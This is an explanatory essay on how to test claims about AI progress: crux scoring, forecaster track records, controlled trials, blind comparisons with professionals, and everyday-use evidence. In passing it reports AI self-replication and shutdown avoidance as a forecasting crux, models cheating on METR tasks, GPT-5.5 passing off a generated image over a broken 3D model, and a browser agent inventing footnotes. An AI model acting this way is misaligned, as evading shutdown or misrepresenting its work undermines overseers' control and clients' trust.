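A good crux must be able to change a person's mind and have a reasonable chance of doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues call this combination the value of information. In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI does this, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%; if not, she will lower it to 15.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two revised estimates average to her original 20%, as they must (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%).

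The score is the amount by which she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. For a belief *p*, a standard measure of uncertainty is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 for someone who is certain and 1 for someone at 50%. Alice starts at H(20%) = 0.722. A "yes" would raise her entropy to 0.855 and a "no" would lower it to 0.627, for an average of 0.707 when weighted by the chance of each answer. She therefore expects the answer to reduce her entropy by 0.015, or about 2.1%. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce it to 0.

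So a question that would move Alice by eight points in one direction or four in the other removes only about a fiftieth of her uncertainty. Yet it scores about as well as the questions the concerned group ranked highest. The table gives each group's median score for some of the questions, as a percentage of what the crystal ball would provide.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
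|---|---|---|
| Do three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimate of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Do two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Does the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Can AI code to the stated standard? | 0.48% | 0% |
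| Does AI solve novel mathematics problems? | 0.29% | 0% |
| Does AI alone write published review articles and top-ten apps? | 0% | 0% |
| Does the US economy grow by an average of 4% a year? | 0% | 0% |

Each group's best question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A trusted colleague's change of mind would sum up a lot of evidence, so the question is reasonable. But it is a poor criterion for a public dispute, because someone in the group has to change their mind first, and the question does not specify what would persuade that person.

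The low scores for coding and mathematics matter more for arguments about moving the goalposts. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, which is at least close to what the participants had in mind. The median sceptic had also said in 2023 that the risk of extinction would be 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it did not. A sceptic who said this in advance is not moving the goalposts by saying now that the results hardly affect the risk, though it may sound evasive.

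The scores are limited because participants answered most of the questions in about ten minutes each, and with eleven people in a group, chance could easily change the ranking. The medians also don't show how much individuals differed. When the researchers looked at each person's own best question, the median score rose to 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics.

### The best crux for one pair

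A question can be informative for two people without bringing their views closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each question would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question by a clear margin was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

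The researchers worked through the median pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

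If the evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael and Blake will disagree more than they do today, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake's level of worry will hardly change. Their disagreement will shrink only if the evaluators find nothing.

Whether Blake and Yael should expect their beliefs to move closer depends on whose probabilities are used. On Blake's figures, Yael's belief will fall on average to about 21.1% (0.15 × 30.5% + 0.85 × 19.4%), which would narrow the gap by 1.8 percentage points. On Yael's figures, her belief will on average stay at 22.9%, as conservation of expected evidence requires, and Blake's will stay at about 0.2%. The researchers' measure uses a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. On that measure, the expected narrowing is 5.35% of the disagreement, or about 1.2 points out of 22.7.

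Arithmetic partly explains why the effect is so small. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. If the sceptics had thought a crux was likely to raise their estimate a lot, their estimate would already have been higher.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* discussed why the concerned side relied on longer arguments. One suggested that it has to, because it is predicting a break with history, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign it isn't good enough. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the superforecasters'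 records on politics and economics carry over to AI.

Experts outside AI are also reluctant to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave complicated answers. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but many better understood when it holds.

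### How the panels have done

The institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, allows a check on the forecasters' records. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the superforecasters there expected AI to win its first gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

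The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, describes a wider check by the institute in September 2025. The superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that occurred, and the experts had also badly underestimated progress. Someone who had given such a result a 50% chance would have rated it about five times as likely as the superforecasters did. But the results are not independent. One unexpected advance in reasoning could have caused several of the misses, so they count for less than the same number of unrelated errors.

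This is good evidence that superforecasters were poor at predicting AI benchmarks in 2022, but much weaker evidence about who is right on extinction. The sceptics' low estimate rested partly on how hard it would be to kill everyone and on how society would respond, and an Olympiad medal has little bearing on either. The institute says its 2030 questions have the same problem, because if one side proves better at predicting AI in 2030, nobody knows how far to trust it about 2100.

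The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median forecast of an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI here means AI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In another report that year, the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. The experts therefore seem to have repeated the error of 2022 on benchmarks, although those results cannot settle when AGI will arrive.

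### Forecasters who changed their numbers

Cotra is a good example of a forecaster who responds to her errors, partly because she publishes them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also publishes the errors in his dated predictions each year. For 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in a survey. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. She expected the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies to reach about $17 billion, but the survey's organisers put it at $30.5 billion. Some of that error may have come from the starting figure they gave her, which a friend of hers thought was too low.

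She forecast revenue of $110 billion for December 2026. Wiblin reported that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion by the end of the year. If that holds, she will have underestimated revenue two years in a row, even after correcting for the first mistake.

Cotra revised her forecast of AI software skills in less than two months. In January, the longest time horizon METR had measured was just under five hours, and she expected 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of at least 15. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error was huge, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks of that length. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and ten months remained in the year. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, wrote in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast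 was much too conservative and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

She changed her forecast before she had to and gave reasons that anyone can check. It may still be impossible to say whether either forecast was right. METR's June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from below her January forecast to above both forecasts, depending on how METR counted cheating, and few people would have thought in January to specify how to count it.

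Others changed their minds without having published a number. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said they needed another decade of work. Two months later, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He changed his mind openly, but he had not said in October what an agent would have to do to impress him, so it is hard to tell how much of his earlier view he gave up.

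### Whether a beaten forecast brings a wider milestone closer

When AI beats a forecast on a benchmark, people tend to predict earlier dates for everything else. Wiblin accepts that progress has been fast but gives four reasons why METR's time horizons are weaker evidence about the full automation of AI research than they seem.

METR's tasks are mostly well-specified programming, which is probably what AI does best. Programming is only part of AI research, and researchers spend a smaller share of their time on it as AI takes it over. If programming took up 40% of a team's time and AI did all of it instantly, the team would work at most 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6), because the other 60% would take as long as before.

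His other two reasons concern the measurement. First, the people who set METR's human baseline were new to the code they worked on, and an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. On such tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to little more than an hour of that employee's work. Second, METR's rule of thumb is that a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts will help with the middle third, but a company can't dismiss its staff if the AI never completes a third of their work.

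Cotra argues that longer horizons could matter more than this, because few year-long tasks are a single job in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. Most big software projects are collections of smaller jobs, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But if her argument is even partly right, automation could arrive soon after a fairly ordinary improvement in the horizon.

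The two disagree about how likely long horizons are without full automation of AI research, and Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation this year a 10% chance and is sure that it would bring a horizon of over 100 hours. If she thinks horizons would also pass 100 hours in half of the cases without automation, seeing this happen should raise her estimate to about 18%. If she thinks they would do so in 90% of those cases, her estimate should rise only to about 11%. Wiblin's four points are reasons to think that long horizons without automation are common.

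In January Cotra gave full automation a 10% chance by the end of 2026, and several other forecasters told her this was a bit high. After the February result, she more than quadrupled her forecast for the horizon but wrote that 10% felt about right again. In August she was still unsure whether her early hits should raise it. A reader can't tell how much weight she gave the software result, because it seems to have offset the other forecasters' doubts. She could have avoided this by also stating in January how likely full automation would be if the horizon passed 100 hours, as the institute's participants did for their cruxes.

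## Controlled trials on real work

Wiblin doubts time horizons mostly because tidy test tasks differ from jobs that somebody needs done. Researchers can study real jobs directly in three main ways. They can randomly assign workers to use AI or do without it, and compare the results. They can ask experts to compare an AI system's work with a professional's without telling them which is which. Or they can give a system a real job and ask whether the client would accept what it produces.

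To apply random assignment to the birthday party, researchers would give half of a group of parents an AI agent and count the hours each parent spent. This could show that the agent is worth using, but not that it can plan a party alone, because the parents would be correcting its mistakes. In a blind comparison, professional organisers would read one plan by the agent and one by a colleague. They could judge which was better on paper, but not whether either would have worked in practice. Asking parents whether they would accept the finished party comes closest to the doubter's own test. But the parents would know that a machine had planned it, which might make them harsher or more lenient.

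### METR's trial with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, and had contributed to them for five years on average. Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

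The programmers completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each. The researchers measured:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. The researchers also paid outside experts for accurate forecasts. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%. Instead, jobs took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The confidence interval, which METR (2026) later gave as 2% to 39% longer, excludes all three forecasts, but its lower end is close to no effect.

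The recorded forecasts made this result hard to dismiss. Without them, believers could have said that everyone knew AI was little help to experts on code they know well. The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which jobs would take longest, but even after the trial they thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, so their mistake was specifically about AI. An employer who asks staff whether AI makes them faster may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

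Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the AI worked without the unwritten rules that the programmers had learned, and its output was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most of these conditions would be absent on a small new project, and the researchers warned against assuming that AI slows programmers down everywhere. The trial refuted the claim that the AI of early 2025 saved time for experts on mature code they knew well, but it did not show that AI cannot program.

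### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 jobs. Jobs took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new programmers 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR believes the true saving is probably larger, but calls the data very weak evidence of its size.

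Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to join, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join told METR they were holding back some jobs. One held back any job that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and adds six minutes to each of the others. Across all ten, AI saves 14% of the time (4 × 0.5 + 6 × 1.1 = 8.6 hours). If the programmer keeps the four jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, it will show a 10% slowdown.

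The first trial also had this problem. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* had held back important or daunting jobs for the same reason, and large open-ended ones because they were hard to define. The participant could believe that AI had slowed work down a few months earlier, but warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

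The second trial had other problems. Some programmers did not finish the jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. An outsider's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), arrived at a 20% speed-up, but only by choosing assumptions that favoured AI to see how much selection might matter. The analyst did not offer this figure as a best guess.

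METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, better-paid trials might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning fixed jobs would stop people from choosing which to submit, but the work would be less like their own. If METR assigned each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing, nobody would have a reason to hold back particular jobs. But keen users would be even less willing to join, and METR would need more people to detect the same effect. In May 2026, METR (2026) also tried a survey about speed and the value of the work. It calls surveys useful but flawed, and its first trial shows why they are flawed.

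A sceptic who promised in 2025 to change her mind if METR repeated its trial and found a clear speed-up would now be unable to settle the question that way. As AI becomes more useful, the people it helps most become the least willing to work without it, so they are less likely to take part and such trials get worse at detecting the benefit. She could have avoided this problem by specifying in advance how many of the invited programmers had to take part, and what evidence she would accept if too few did.

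### Naming the main outcome in advance

A trial usually produces many results, and people who want a particular answer can often find a result that supports it. To prevent this, researchers pre-register the trial by publicly recording which outcome is the main one before they have the data.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of whether AI helps beginners acquire laboratory skills that could be misused, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came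 from. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The trial therefore found no significant difference in its planned analysis.

Other results looked better for AI. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made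 success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Someone worried about AI and biology could have reported only the significant result on cells, and someone who thought the worry exaggerated could have reported only the main outcome. Reporting only the result on cells would have been worse, because it ignores how many chances the trial had to produce a significant result. The researchers compared the groups on the main outcome and on four separate tasks, first for everyone and then for the regular attenders, which makes ten comparisons. If AI made no difference and the ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant at the 5% level would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

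METR could also have reported a different result from its first trial by choosing another measure or analysis. When programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a job to take, so AI would have seemed to make them more productive if METR had measured output that way. For time, a simple comparison of averages gives a slowdown of 34%. The 19% figure adjusts for the jobs with AI happening to be slightly harder.

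An outcome named in advance can still be uninformative. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Experts and superforecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing. When each hypothesis is given the base rate that best fits the data, the main result is only about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds. But the trial is strong evidence against the larger effects that people had predicted. If AI could get 27% of beginners through the core tasks, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did.

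The researchers also lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original mark too hard to reach. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have done it to favour either side. This is a useful exception to the rule that nobody should change a pass mark after a trial starts.

The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Many participants also used them in a limited way. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Such clumsy use belongs in a test of whether AI helps ordinary beginners, but the trial probably understates what a determined and skilled user could achieve with AI.

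### Blind comparison with professionals

OpenAI's GDPval has AI systems do the work without a human user, then compares the results with professionals' work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For example, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quotation for a customer, and a supervisor at a firm of private investigators compiles a report on an insurance claim. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by people and AI systems, spending more than an hour on each comparison.

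At the launch, the best system was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the graders judged as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties. Because ties count in the AI's favour, a system exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%:

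score at parity = (100% + share of ties) ÷ 2

With 14% ties, a model on par with professionals would win or tie 57% of comparisons, so GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly ahead of them on these tasks, while Opus 4.1 had been a little behind. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September and reported that the model needed about half as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol. But as Brand and Burnham explain, Artificial Analysis ranks models against each other, so its version doesn't measure how often a model matches a professional.

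The comparison was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so one grader's verdict on one task means little.

Appearance also affected the scores. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares until the researchers told it to check its work, and their improved instructions raised its win rate by five points. A client might reasonably reject a report for such flaws, but a sceptic who doubts that AI can get the figures right should ask for a separate accuracy score. She should also ask how bad the failures were, because the score doesn't distinguish a slightly weaker report from a disastrous one.

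GDPval's tasks are also tidier than most work. The instructions contain everything the system needs, and it can't ask questions. OpenAI's researchers found that models did worse with less context. In February 2026 Epoch AI complained that systems had matched the professionals soon after GDPval's launch while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Slow adoption could explain part of that gap, but Brand and Burnham also expect a high score to mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI can take over whole jobs.

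### Whether the client would accept the work

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, mostly from the freelance site Upwork. On average, each project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $600. In one, the freelancer made a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five short animations of it. In another, the freelancer arranged *Singing in the Rain* for a particular group of instruments.

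Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, takes the majority view of three judges and reports 94.4% agreement. *Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that the best system at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The table also includes later results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the verdicts of an AI judge that the center's researchers tried out.

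| System | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 2.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | – |

The Decoder first reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. At that point the judges had seen only 218 of the projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

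Better models account for only part of the rise since the launch. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. The launch score therefore probably understated what AI could do at the time. The comparison between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is fairer, although Fable 5 had a larger budget ($150 per project, compared with $50) because it costs more to run.

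If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable project would cost about $950 in computing ($150 ÷ 0.158), more than the average freelancer charged. Most projects did not reach the limit, so the true cost is lower, but someone would still have to separate the acceptable projects from the rest.

The AI judge gave the older models used to calibrate it about the same scores as people did. It overrated both newer models by a factor of two or three, though it still ranked the systems in nearly the right order. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted pictures of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model, and GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. Only a judge who opened the 3D model would notice. A criterion that relies on an AI judge should therefore require people to check a sample of the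 judge's verdicts on each new system.

In February 2026 the best AI scores were 74% on GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, so believers and sceptics could each cite an accurate figure. GDPval is mainly research and writing, while the Index is mainly design, video and sound, with projects about four times as long. Systems did no worse on the Index's longer projects, so length was not the main obstacle.

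In software, the equivalent of a client's acceptance is whether a project's maintainers would merge a change, meaning add it to the official code. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often make the core of a change work without help. But the agents usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so their code was not ready to merge. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which only run automatic checks, would count some of that code as a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, but passing the checks is still different from satisfying the maintainers.

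Scientists could apply a similar standard to research. A team might give an AI agent two unpublished questions it had already worked on, then decide whether the agent's papers were good enough to publish. The researchers would know the questions better than anyone, but they might prefer their own approach. Rejecting both papers would rule out only success rates above about 78%, so the team would learn more about what went wrong than about how often the agent fails.

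### One employee's job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes a much cheaper test that anyone with a desk job could copy. Its writer, an Epoch AI employee, chose three tasks that staff had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and published the results with forecasts. A task counted as done only if the writer would want to use the result in practice.

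| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Working site, but wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from survey data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that the writer would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
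| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | Main text copied to Substack, but footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The economic model has more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked from the published paper and the original website. It quickly built a version that looked right, but that version's forecasts of world output were far from the original model's, and it lacked a feature for comparing scenarios.

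For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 received the survey questions and results. Its first draft had no graphs, skipped some questions and offered explanations without evidence. The writer sent about forty comments over two rounds. Claude then added graphs and links but misplaced some labels, and the prose was still stiff and partly inaccurate.

The third task is dull work that takes a person two hours, and AI did worst on it. Claude, working through a web browser, struggled even to copy the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

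The writer's forecasts make the test more useful than a list of complaints. If the three tasks are independent, the forecasts imply a 77% chance that AI will do none of them by the end of 2026 (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). Someone who gave each task an even chance would put the probability of three failures at 12.5%. Three failures would therefore favour the writer's view over the other by about six to one, while even one success would mildly surprise the writer.

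A repeat would need the same standard and about the same effort, but a new article, because the original was already online and the writer had to ask Claude not to look at it. The repeat should also record how far each system got, since an agent that copies every footnote but forgets one picture would fail despite having improved a great deal.

The writer doesn't claim that the job would end if AI succeeded at all three tasks. If AI learned to prepare good questions for Epoch AI's podcast, for instance, staff would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. A person who says "my job is just writing articles" will probably expect automation too soon, because people notice the other parts of the job only when AI takes over the writing.

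### Judges who know they are judging AI

The Epoch AI writer was testing whether AI could replace them, and knew that AI had produced the work. A sceptic in that position might find fault with an article that would have seemed fine from a colleague, and an enthusiast might overlook real faults. Nobody else can check whether the work meets a standard such as "good enough for me to want to use".

One reply is that the user's acceptance is the standard that matters. If an editor won't put her name to an AI's article, she has to write it herself, whatever her reasons, so the AI has saved her no work. This is a good reply if the claim is that AI is worth using in her job. Her refusal is weaker evidence against the claim that AI can write as well as her colleagues, because she might have refused the article only because a machine wrote it.

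Anyone can confirm that footnotes are invented or that a copy of an economic model gives the wrong numbers, so the writer's possible bias hardly affects those two results, but the verdict on the article depends more on taste. A fairer test would mix the AI's draft with drafts by colleagues who had the same data and received the same number of comments. The editor would choose which drafts she would publish before learning who wrote them. If she then changed her mind, others could see how much the label mattered to her.

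Hiding who did the work does not make a judge careful, however. A judge who saw only GPT-5.5's bathroom picture would have been fooled whether or not she knew its source, and knowing that an AI made it might have made her suspicious and so more likely to open the 3D model. Judges should therefore be told what to inspect, but not who did the work.

Using many judges reduces the influence of one person's taste. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. The paper found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on a few. If that pattern continues, an employer who repeats a trial every few months should be able to see a system approaching the pass mark.

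Public bodies have particular reason to run their own trials. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. They found no benchmark that met all their criteria, which included realistic public-sector tasks and measures of cost and fairness. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) offer a way to choose what to try first. They match the abilities a task requires, according to the people who do it, with those an AI system has shown on benchmarks. They recommend using the scores only to draw up a shortlist, and compare them to an aptitude test, which can help an employer choose whom to hire but does not replace a probationary period.

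## Records of AI systems in everyday use

A controlled trial lasts weeks or months, and its participants know that somebody is watching. Some sceptics would rather wait to see whether people keep using an AI system for a job after the novelty has gone, and what goes wrong when they do. In the birthday party example, they would ask for an agent that parents have paid to use for several years, with a record of the complaints.

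### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known argument for judging AI this way. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and their newsletter of the same name, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Between development and deployment, somebody has to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better models do little to speed up the later steps. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

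The paper *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, so it doesn't use "normal" to mean unimportant. In slides on the paper, which have the same title, Narayanan expects the transformation to unfold "over decades". The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that a technology that automated most human work would be highly abnormal.

In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan thinks that an AI agent, such as one that books travel, will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Mistakes there cost money, and customers may not want to have systems tested on them. If he is right, people have to use a system for a long time before it can do the job well, so use helps create the ability as well as providing a record of it.

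### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor have said more than most sceptics about which evidence would move them.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent that shops or plans a wedding reliably, but too slowly and expensively to sell | "Super convincing" |
| Skills learned in games and simulations carry over to open-ended real tasks | Would count against the speed limit |
| AI companies let AI lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums | Would substantially change Narayanan's views |
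| AI that matches top people at virtually everything, in use within ten years | Their view would have failed |
| AI beats experts on most existing benchmarks | They expect this within a few years |
| One disappointing or impressive new model | No change |

The last three answers come from their newsletter and from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement in Asterisk that they wrote with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Both sides agreed that they would not be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

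The wedding planner is the most useful entry because it doesn't require anyone to adopt the agent. Narayanan told Cotra that a reliable agent would impress him even if nobody could afford it, because he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He therefore accepts a demonstration, as long as it shows that the agent is reliable and not just that it succeeded once.

The two are also consistent about new models. When interest in their essay rose after people found GPT-5 disappointing, they called this strange, because their argument does not depend on progress slowing down. Since they did not claim the disappointment as support, they can fairly refuse to treat a strong model as evidence against their argument.

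Their tests lack numbers, however. Nobody has said how many weddings the agent must plan or who would judge them. Narayanan defends this by arguing that questions with clear yes-or-no answers tend to be too narrow, and that it is better to compare whole worldviews using many indicators and human judgement. Precise tests do tend to favour AI, as Cotra found with her own forecasts. But if each side chooses the indicators and weighs them afterwards, both can find support in the same events.

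They have predicted more specifically that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A judge would still need to know how large a lead is meaningful, and whether giving money to charity counts as acting against one's interests.

### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to grade them every January until 2050. He labelled each one "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime". In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that the predictions have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall.

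One of Brooks's clear misses was his prediction about a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not fall into repetitive patterns. He had expected a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and products in 2025. Language models largely solved repetition, but he thinks they still lack the memory of past events they would need to follow a person's life. "I was too optimistic," he wrote. Some chatbots could by then draw on earlier conversations, so a more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

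Brooks's scoring favours predictions of slow progress. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if progress is faster than expected, so someone who thought that nothing would ever happen would get full marks. For example, Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he says he was far too optimistic, but the prediction counts as correct, as it would if people stopped buying electric cars altogether.

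Brooks's predictions with a "by" date can instead prove wrong if the event doesn't happen in time. In mid-2026, Brooks (2026) conceded in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had been wrong to expect frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, because both companies in the business had stopped flying.

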